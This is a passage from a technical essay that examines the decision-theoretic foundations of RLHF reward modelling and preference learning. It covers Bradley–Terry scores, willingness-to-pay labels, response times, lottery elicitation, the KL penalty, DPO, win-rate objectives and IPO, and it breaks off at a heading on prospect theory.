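We can illustrate the proof with the diner from earlier, who likes curry best and the sandwich least. We give curry a utility of 1 and the sandwich 0. Continuity guarantees that some gamble between curry and the sandwich is exactly as good as soup. If that gamble has a 60% chance of curry, we give soup a utility of 0.6. Suppose a mystery box has a 50% chance of soup, 20% of curry and 30% of a sandwich. Independence lets us swap the soup for the equally good gamble, so the box amounts to a chance of curry of $0.5 \cdot 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5$, and a sandwich otherwise. That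 0.5 is also the box's expected utility. We can reduce any box to a chance of curry in this way, and the diner prefers whichever box has the higher chance.

Only the values 1 and 0 were arbitrary, so the utilities are cardinal, meaning unique up to the choice of scale and origin. Soup is 60% of the way from the sandwich to curry solely because of the diner's attitude to a gamble.

The argument would still have a gap even if a labeller's preferences satisfied all four axioms, because of what the labeller is asked to compare.

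### Labellers never choose between gambles

RLHF labellers compare finished answers, so their data contain nothing like the diner's 60%. The next step averages their scores all the same.

Replacing each score $r$ in the Moon landing example with $1 - e^{-r}$ keeps the ranking the same but changes whether a gamble beats a sure thing. A stays at 0, B becomes 0.50 and C becomes 0.83. On the original scores, an equal chance of A or C averages 0.90, which beats the 0.69 from choosing B for certain. The same gamble averages only 0.42 on the new scores, so B is better. Economists use this formula to describe a person who dislikes risk. A labeller could easily rank C above B and B above A, yet prefer that every child get B, a decent explanation, than that half get C and half get A, the worst one.

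The win rates are consistent with the new numbers if labellers' choice sharpness differs between pairs. C beats B more often than B beats A, yet the new numbers give C a smaller lead over B (0.33) than B has over A (0.50). With a sharpness of 1.39 for A against B and 3.30 for B against C, the new utilities reproduce the observed win rates of 2/3 and 3/4. Such a difference is quite possible, since some pairs are easier to compare than others. Even if sharpness were constant, the scores would still describe how reliably people tell finished answers apart, and using them to predict attitudes to gambles would require a further assumption.

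The order of the scores is enough if training can pick the best answer to every prompt, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes, but not in general. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy, or the limited size of the network, may prevent training from improving every answer at once. Some answers then improve at the expense of others, and the sizes of the gaps between scores determine which ones improve.

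### What comparisons identify

The expected utility theorem leaves the choice of zero and unit open. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave more open, because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that we can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without affecting the comparisons. So if a limerick scores 3 and a tax calculation scores 1, the limerick may not be the better answer, and both may be bad.

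This turns out not to matter for training. Users choose the prompts and the policy chooses only the answers, so a constant for each prompt raises every policy's average by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all possible language models in the same way if and only if

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\,r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

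The constant $b$ may vary between prompts, but $a$ must be the same for all of them. A reward model can therefore put the zero point anywhere for each prompt, but it has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between scores right across prompts. For example, its scores must reflect how much a better medical answer is worth compared with a better poem.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score gap depends on labellers' error rates, because the fitted gap is the utility gap multiplied by choice sharpness. Suppose that correcting a dangerous dose in a medical answer is worth 10 units of utility and correcting a spelling mistake is worth 0.5. Labellers spot the spelling mistake easily, so their sharpness is 6. Few of them know the right dose, so their sharpness there is only 0.2. The score gaps are then 3 for the spelling and 2 for the dose, and labellers choose the correct spelling 95%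 of the time and the correct dose 88% of the time. Training therefore rewards the spelling correction 1.5 times as much as the dose correction, although it is worth only a twentieth as much.

Better-informed labellers would not solve the problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that if all labellers notice both mistakes, both corrections win almost every time, and the model gives them equal importance. A win rate measures how clearly one answer is better, not how much better it is.

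Most pairs have no win rate because only one labeller sees each of them, so the network fills in the missing frequencies by pooling similar pairs. If the answer without spelling mistakes wins 95 out of 100 otherwise even comparisons, the network can learn that good spelling adds about $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ to the score. This win rate is for a type of difference, averaged over many prompts and labellers, and it depends on which differences the network treats as alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a labeller who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the labeller cared about caution, how much about brevity, or which of two longer answers they would have chosen.

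### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, under certain assumptions, no number of comparisons is enough to find the best model.

They begin with a preference relation over whole language models, which they take to be the developer's own. It satisfies the four axioms. From this they derive that the developer values a model $\pi$ at

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

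where $r(x,y)$ reflects both the quality of the answer and the importance of the prompt. The derivation borrows a result about decisions under uncertainty, with prompts in the role of possible states of the world. Each record in the dataset gives a prompt, two answers, and the answer that the developer's preferences rank higher. No label is ever wrong. An algorithm receives these records and a set of feasible models, and has to return the best model in the set, whatever the set is and whatever the developer prefers.

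To show that no algorithm can do this, suppose the set contains two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better medical answer, and model 2 gives the better poem. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another about the poem, but they agree on which answer and which poem are better. Their records are therefore identical, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

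The proof is sound, so what it shows depends on its assumptions. The most surprising assumption is that labels contain no errors, because the Bradley–Terry model uses errors to estimate the size of a gap. If labellers chose with constant sharpness, the two developers' win rates would differ, and enough repeated comparisons would tell the developers apart. The theorem does not rule this out. Whitfill and Slocum's case against Bradley–Terry rests on their separate argument that frequency is a poor guide to importance.

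Valuing a model by a sum over prompts also means that the value of one answer cannot depend on the others. Suppose two users ask the same question in different words, and the developer would accept either of two answers as long as both users get the same one. This preference for consistency violates the independence axiom. No sum can express it, because whether switching the second user's answer is an improvement depends on what the first user was told.

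The theorem also concerns only whether success is guaranteed. If one feasible model is better on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for real conflicts between prompts by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples while training a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss. This suggests that conflicts are fairly common, although mislabelled examples could account for some of the increases.

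The theorem is in one respect stronger than it looks, because the two developers can agree about every lottery over answers to a single prompt and still disagree about which prompt matters more. Asking labellers to choose between B and an even gamble on A or C would show how they weigh those three explanations, but not how much explaining the Moon landing matters compared with giving medical advice.

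### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for their willingness to pay. The labeller picks the better answer and states the most they would spend to receive it instead of the worse one. Training then chooses scores whose gaps match these amounts, by minimising

$$\sum \big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is the amount stated for moving from $y$ to $y'$. Because every amount is in the same currency, gaps on different prompts become comparable.

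Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided more than 25,000 of these judgements. They reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing alone. One high value, 6.34, was for preferring an answer that listed common data structures over a spreadsheet error message. One low value, 0.13, was for a choice between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other.

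To check that the amounts were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on them and another with ordinary DPO on the winners alone. The first model's score gaps predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than the second's. We would expect a model trained on amounts to predict them better, so this shows only that labellers state amounts in a fairly regular way, not that the amounts measure importance.

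They also count it against Bradley–Terry that the amounts are more tightly clustered in the middle than a logistic distribution would be. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes that the *errors* in a comparison are logistic, while the spread of utility gaps across a dataset depends on which answers someone chose to pair.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to read everything and say which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%, with ties counted as successes for both. This is the best evidence in the study because it compares the methods with people's preferences between models, which are what the theorem is about. It also suggests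 that adding up amounts over prompts works reasonably well. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which may have inflated the difference.

In a simulation, an existing reward model replaced the labellers and supplied the exact size of each gap. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the gaps reached an average reward 50% higher than one trained with DPO. Human amounts are much less precise, and the results with real data were correspondingly smaller:

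| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer, all pairs weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

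Training on amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but it shifted the model's successes from style towards substance, as intended. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The benefit also depends heavily on the KL coefficient. When they weighted pairs by stated amount, the advantage was 28.4 points at a coefficient of 0.01, 3.9 points at 0.1 and 5.4 points at 0.25. On three benchmarks with objectively correct answers, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 points.

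The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much to the labeller as $1. This is plausible for small sums but doubtful for a dangerous medical error, where a person's wealth limits what they can offer. The method is therefore least reliable for the high-stakes cases that motivated it. For example, a student might offer $1 to correct some spelling and $200 to avoid being poisoned, even though avoiding poison is worth more to them than 200 spelling corrections.

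The labellers also didn't pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend using stated amounts by citing experimental economics, where stated and real payments are often similar. Overstating every amount by half would make no difference, because a common factor cancels out. Uneven exaggeration would be a problem, for example if labellers overstated what they would pay for safety because it seemed respectable.

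The weakest step is how they combine the labellers' amounts. They divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, on the grounds that multiplying a whole reward function by one constant changes nothing, but using a different constant for each labeller changes how much their prompts count relative to each other. A labeller who received mostly medical questions would have their large amounts shrunk to match those of a colleague who received requests for limericks. Random assignment would reduce this problem but leave the harder one of comparing utilities between people. The theorem concerned a single developer's preferences, whereas these amounts come from five people, who agreed about 67% of the time on a separate set of shared examples.

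### Graded labels and response times

Labellers can express the strength of a preference without using money by saying whether an answer is slightly or much better. Many developers already collect such grades, though Lambert and colleagues note that developers often reduce them to a winner and a loser before training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) keeps the grades and learns thresholds along with the scores, so that a gap between two answers' scores counts as "slightly better" above one threshold and "better" above the next. On held-out data, its method predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time, though being within one level is a lenient standard if there are only a few levels.

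Another approach uses the time a labeller takes to decide. In a drift-diffusion model, the labeller accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the utility gap $d$. With barriers at $a$ and $-a$, the chance of choosing the better answer and the average decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}.$$

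The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. Response times add the most information when one answer is clearly better, because the choices are then nearly always the same. With $a = 1$ and a gap of 3, the better answer has a 99.75% chance of being chosen, so we would expect the worse one to be chosen about once in 400 judgements. At a gap of 6, the better answer's chance rises to more than 99.999%, a difference that would take many judgements to detect, while the average response time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17.

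Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that the error from using choices alone can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that choices alone are not enough in general for a model to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but that choices with response times are. Both results depend on the drift-diffusion model being correct.

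Response times also solve only part of the scale problem. If the barrier is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues' method recovers $d/a$ instead of $d$. A labeller who takes extra care over medical questions has a higher barrier there, which makes the medical gaps look smaller. A more basic problem is that people decide quickly when a difference is obvious, even if it is unimportant. They can spot a spelling mistake in a moment but may need minutes of reading to find a wrong dose, so a fast decision is no better a sign of importance than a high win rate.

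*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeller, faster decisions tend to reflect stronger preferences. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and fits scores so that faster decisions correspond to larger gaps between the two responses' scores. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data.

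Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers, with four judgements per pair. Sorting the comparisons by response time performed poorly, perhaps because the recorded time included filling in ratings and reasons. Sorting by whether labellers had called the difference slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Sorting by how many of the four labellers agreed raised it by 3.0 points.

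Using agreement is useful to developers because it reached the Bradley–Terry model's final benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among four people is a win rate from a sample of four. It adds the frequencies that single labels leave out, but it would still rate the spelling correction as highly as the medical one.

### Asking about gambles

Another approach, based on the expected utility theorem, is to let labellers choose between lotteries. They could choose between B for certain and a gamble that yields C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. If the fitted scores are also the labellers' utilities, they should be indifferent at $p = 0.69/1.79 \approx 0.39$. If the rescaled numbers are right, they should be indifferent at $p = 0.50/0.83 = 0.60$. At $p = 0.5$, labellers would mostly choose the gamble in the first case and B in the second. The test doesn't depend on the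 logistic curve, because an indifferent labeller chooses each option half the time under any symmetric noise and at any sharpness.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, work out the statistics for lotteries with money prizes. They add Gumbel noise to each lottery's expected utility, so the chance of choosing lottery $X$ over lottery $Y$ is

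$$P(X \succ Y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[u(X)] - \mathbb{E}[u(Y)])\big).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with expected utilities in place of scores. Choices still identify only the product of utility and sharpness, so Chen and Liu fix the utilities of the smallest and largest prizes at 0 and 1. The utilities of the other prizes then have definite positions between those two, as the diner's soup did.

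Estimating utilities from choices between lotteries requires lotteries that are varied enough. If every question offers the same 50-50 gamble against the same certain prize, the answers can't be used to estimate the utilities of the other prizes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its basic model could estimate how strongly a chooser responds to expected utility, but the data left the utilities poorly determined. Adding lotteries with known probabilities solves this only if there are at least as many sufficiently different lotteries as utilities to estimate.

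Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated investor. Applying it to chatbots would be harder, because a labeller would have to imagine a chatbot that gives one long answer 60% of the time and another otherwise. Gambles within one prompt also don't show how much one prompt matters relative to another, so some gambles would have to span several prompts. For example, a labeller might choose between a guaranteed improvement to a poem and a one-in-ten chance of correcting a medical error. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat their choices between risky options only about 75–85% of the time, so a developer would need many judgements to locate each point of indifference.

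## Choosing the chatbot's behaviour: expected reward and the penalty for change

Once the three explanations of the Moon landing have scores, the developer still has to decide how often the chatbot should give each one. Maximising the expected score alone would mean giving C every time. The standard RLHF objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt it is

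$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

and training averages this over prompts. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is the price of movement in units of reward. Here are four policies for the Moon landing prompt, where the scores are 0, 0.69 and 1.79:

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected score | KL divergence | $J$ at $\beta = 1$ | $J$ at $\beta = \tfrac12$ |
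|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (reference) | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1/9, 2/9, 6/9 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.79 | 2.30 | −0.51 | 0.64 |

Always giving C is worse than leaving the model unchanged when $\beta = 1$ but better when $\beta = 0.5$, though even then it is not the best policy in the table.

A real prompt has too many possible answers to compute $J$ by summing over them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workaround, in which the model writes an answer $y$ and the reinforcement learning algorithm treats $r(y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ as the reward for $y$. The average of this quantity over the model's answers is exactly $J$.

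### The best policy

Suppose we shift a little probability from one answer to another. The effect on $J$ depends on the derivative of $J$ with respect to each answer's probability, which is

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta.$$

If this were larger for one answer than for another, moving probability towards the first would improve the policy. At the best policy it must therefore be the same for every answer, so $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ equals some constant $c$. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\,e^{-c/\beta}$, and since the probabilities have to add up to 1,

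$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the solution is unique because $J$ is strictly concave.

In the example, $e^r$ is 1, 2 and 6. At $\beta = 1$, we multiply 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by these numbers and get 0.6 each time, so every answer has probability 1/3. At $\beta = \tfrac12$, the multipliers are the squares 1, 4 and 36, which gives 0.6, 1.2 and 3.6. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9. At $\beta = 0.1$, C has more than 99.99% of the probability.

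The solution is easier to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Training at $\beta = 1$ therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by the labellers' odds. The reference policy produces B three times as often as C, and labellers prefer C to B by 3 to 1, so the trained policy produces B and C equally often. Halving $\beta$ squares the labellers' odds in this product.

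An answer with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero, however high its reward. The optimal policy depends on the rewards and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so the meaning of $\beta$ depends on the units of the scores. Fitted scores are utilities multiplied by choice sharpness. If a developer hires labellers who are twice as sharp, the differences between fitted scores double, and training at the old $\beta$ has the same effect as halving $\beta$ would have had with the original scores. A value of $\beta$ that worked well on one dataset may therefore work poorly on the next.

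The formula describes the ideal. As Fan notes, the algorithms that developers run optimise substitutes for this objective and may not reach its optimum.

### What the penalty is for

We have not yet explained why a developer should penalise changes to the chatbot's behaviour at all. The literature contains several explanations, and they imply different values of $\beta$.

Most engineers would call the penalty a safeguard. Rafailov and colleagues say it keeps the trained policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. On this view, $\beta$ reflects how unreliable the reward model is, so it should fall as the reward model improves and be zero if the reward is perfect. The only way to find the right $\beta$ is to train policies with several values and have people judge them, because the reward model's scores can't be used to detect its own errors. The penalty is a crude safeguard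 because it depends on how rare an answer was under the reference policy, not on how accurately the reward model scores it. Even if labellers had compared explanation C a thousand times, the penalty for moving towards it would be just as large.

The same formula describes people with limited capacity to process information or, as Zeng and colleagues add, an aversion to ambiguity. For instance, a diner who orders soup out of habit switches only when the gain is worth the effort of working out whether the curry is better today. Here $\beta$ describes the chooser, and a researcher would estimate it from observed choices. It is hard to see what $\beta$ would measure about a developer. Training costs money, but the bill depends on the hardware and the number of training steps, not on the KL divergence, and a trained model can write C with no more computation than A. This reading therefore gives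 no reason for the penalty in RLHF unless somebody identifies a burden on the developer that grows with the divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer a reading in which the penalty is not a precaution at all. In Bayesian inference, one multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. The solution above has this form, with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

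$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising $J$ is the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this variational inference.

At $\beta = 1$ we could produce the same posterior without any training, by drawing answers from the reference policy and discarding some of them. If we keep A with probability 1/6, B with probability 1/3 and C always, the surviving answers split equally among the three. Korbak and colleagues regard this filtering as another way to approximate the same target. They recommend separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it, because either can go wrong without the other. The target can also be defined without a score. For a chatbot that must never swear, it could be the reference policy with all answers containing swear words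 removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled.

Korbak and colleagues' main argument is that, without the penalty, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. Researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety this way in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because we would not want a language model that produces a single text. They add that methods which approach a target distribution without reinforcement learning also work well, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that the penalty accounts for RLHF's success.

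That conclusion seems too strong, because whether a single answer is a failure depends on the prompt. A user who asks for ten cat names wants variety, but a user who asks for a translation may want only the best one. Korbak and colleagues concede this in a footnote, though they reply that a full distribution still helps to measure the model's uncertainty. Where people do want variety, a reward that scores answers individually leaves out something they value, so the reward was faulty after all.

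"Prior" is also a loose term for the reference policy. The policy gives A a probability of 0.6 because people who write demonstrations tend to write such answers, not because anyone was 60% confident that A was best. Fan more cautiously calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood.

Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers limited guidance on $\beta$. Setting $\beta = \tfrac12$ squares the labellers' odds, as a Bayesian would after hearing the same verdict from two independent judges, so $1/\beta$ acts as the number of times the evidence is counted. A common setting, 0.1, treats each score as if it were ten independent, identical scores. That would be hard to justify as inference, though the setting may still be good for other reasons.

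### Whether the developer still maximises expected utility

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If one policy is worth 2 and another is worth 4, tossing a fair coin to decide between them is worth 3. The penalised objective is not linear in this way. At $\beta = 1$, always giving A is worth $0 - \ln(1/0.6) = -0.51$, and so is always giving C, so a developer with this objective is indifferent between the two. But giving each half the time has an expected score of 0.90 and a divergence of 0.71, so it is worth 0.18. The developer therefore strictly prefers a coin toss between two equally good policies to either of them. The independence axiom forbids this, because mixing A with C should be no better than mixing C with C.

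Korbak and colleagues point out that we can write the objective as an expected reward by folding the penalty into a new reward, $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \beta \log \pi(y)$, which is what the reinforcement learning algorithm receives. The reward for an answer then depends on how likely the policy is to give it, whereas in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the utility of an outcome does not depend on its probability.

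We can keep expected utility by treating the penalty as a limit on the options. Suppose the developer maximises the expected score among policies whose divergence is at most 0.24. The best of these policies gives each answer a third of the time, as does the solution to the penalised objective at $\beta = 1$. With a limit of 1.01, the best policy matches the solution at $\beta = \tfrac12$. The developer is then an ordinary expected utility maximiser choosing from a restricted set of policies, and $\beta$ is the rate at which relaxing the restriction would raise the expected score. Practitioners sometimes set a target divergence instead of fixing $\beta$. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning baseline with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12.

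This defence only moves the problem, because the limit still needs a justification. If the justification is that the reward model may be wrong, then the decision problem should include uncertainty about the reward, and a penalty on divergence is at best a simple approximation to including it.

### Training without a reward model

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy is optimal:

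$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rest into the usual loss for reward models and obtained the DPO loss:

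$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The language model takes the place of the reward model. An answer's implicit score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training, so every score starts at zero. Training on each comparison makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each update is weighted so that it shrinks as the scores come to agree with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

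In the example, a policy that chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3 each has implicit scores of $\ln(0.333/0.6) = -0.59$ for A, 0.11 for B and 1.20 for C at $\beta = 1$. Adding $\ln Z = \ln 1.8 = 0.59$ to each recovers the original scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.79. A developer could therefore compute the policy directly from the win rates of 2/3 and 3/4, without computing the scores first.

DPO learns "directly" from preferences only in the sense that it does without a separate reward network and a reinforcement learning loop. The decision theory is the same. DPO still assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers, and that the developer wants to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Labellers never choose between gambles, and the method treats their error rates as if they measured how much an improvement is worth.

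The equivalence also holds only at the optimum. Raheja and Pochhi stress that nothing in DPO enforces the KL penalty before training reaches it, and that methods which learn from a fixed dataset need comparisons covering a much wider range of answers than methods which generate new answers during training. In the example, suppose labellers had compared only A and B. At $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, and C does not appear in it. The policies (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) both minimise the loss, although the second gives 90% of the probability to C, which nobody has judged. An explicit penalty would have ruled out the second policy unless the reward model gave C a high score.

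Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when its instructions asked for concise summaries and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed which method won. The results support the claim that DPO is about as good as reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind and far simpler to run, but they are weaker evidence that it is better.

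### Expected score or win rate

Developers usually evaluate a chatbot by its win rate, yet they train it on expected score. The two are different quantities. If we draw an opposing answer from the reference policy, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a chance of winning of

$$0.6 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0.3 \cdot \tfrac13 + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac17 = 0.41,$$

where a tie against an identical answer counts as half a win. The same calculation gives 0.58 for B and 0.79 for C. The order is the same as for the scores, but the spacing is slightly different. Consider a policy that gives C 40% of the time and A otherwise. Its expected score is 0.72, which beats the 0.69 from always giving B. Its win rate is 0.564, which is lower than B's 0.575.

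*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that developers should judge every method by win rate. It proves that any evaluation outside a broad family of win rates either conflicts with the labellers' preferences or ignores how often the model gives each answer. The family includes transformed win rates. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the expected score is one of these, because it equals the average log-odds of winning, up to a constant. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer plain win rate to expected score when Bradley–Terry holds. It matters when Bradley–Terry fails, because win rates still have a meaning then, whereas a score is only a by-product of fitting the wrong model.

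In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) set out an objective that replaces the expected score with the win rate against the reference policy and keeps the KL penalty. They favour it because common benchmarks measure win rates, and because it needs no reward model if one can obtain preferences in another way. When they use a reward model, they count only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Stretching the scores therefore doesn't change the objective, which removes one worry about what the gaps between them mean.

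Another worry about maximising win rate is that it makes the value of an answer depend on what an earlier model used to write. With wins counted in this way, A, B and C win 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95 of the time against the reference policy. An even gamble on A or C wins 0.625, so always giving B is now better, although the gamble had the higher expected score. B does well because the reference policy mostly writes A, which B beats. If the reference policy had written C 60% of the time and A only 10%, B would win 0.25 and the gamble 0.375, so the gamble would be better, even though the three explanations and the six-year-old are the same. Some methods avoid a fixed opponent by looking for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, and these matter most when preferences run in cycles.

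### When every label agrees

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, bring both choices under one formula. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the chance that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the policy that supplies the opposing answers. The developer picks a non-decreasing function $\Psi$ and maximises

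$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $\Psi(p) = p$, the objective is the penalised win rate. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then $\Psi(p(y \succ y'))$ equals $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over opponents gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

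The standard method is one choice of $\Psi$ among many, and an odd one. It uses the log-odds of $p$, which grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to $\Psi$, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 2.2, though few people would say that the first improvement matters more to users.

In the extreme case, every label on a pair agrees. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of 1 requires an infinite gap in scores. The multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ then drives the losing answer's probability to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty has no effect. The labels on a pair can all agree even when labellers in general do not. If labellers prefer one answer 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). When only one person judges each pair, as was usual in the InstructGPT data, every pair is unanimous.

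Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF avoids this problem. Its reward model never learns the infinite reward gaps because developers restrain its training, which leaves it underfitted. This underfitting helps keep the policy near its starting point. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though developers can recover some of it by stopping training early.

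The remedy the paper proposes, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$. If the dataset samples two answers equally often and one always wins, their average win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, so training multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. This factor is 1.6 at $\beta = 1$ and about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the penalty still matters in both cases. The paper's tests use artificial problems with a handful of actions, so they confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often the failure harms a real chatbot.

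Bounding the effect of agreement is also a decision about values. Suppose every labeller rejects an answer because it gives a lethal dose of a medicine. The infinite gap is then the right conclusion, but under IPO at $\beta = 1$ the answer would keep most of its original probability. Log-odds suit a developer who wants some answers never to appear, while win rate suits one who suspects that unanimous labels are mostly an accident of small samples. The same dataset contains both answers that should never appear and answers that were rejected unanimously by chance, and each function treats the two alike.

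### Prospect theory in place of expected utility

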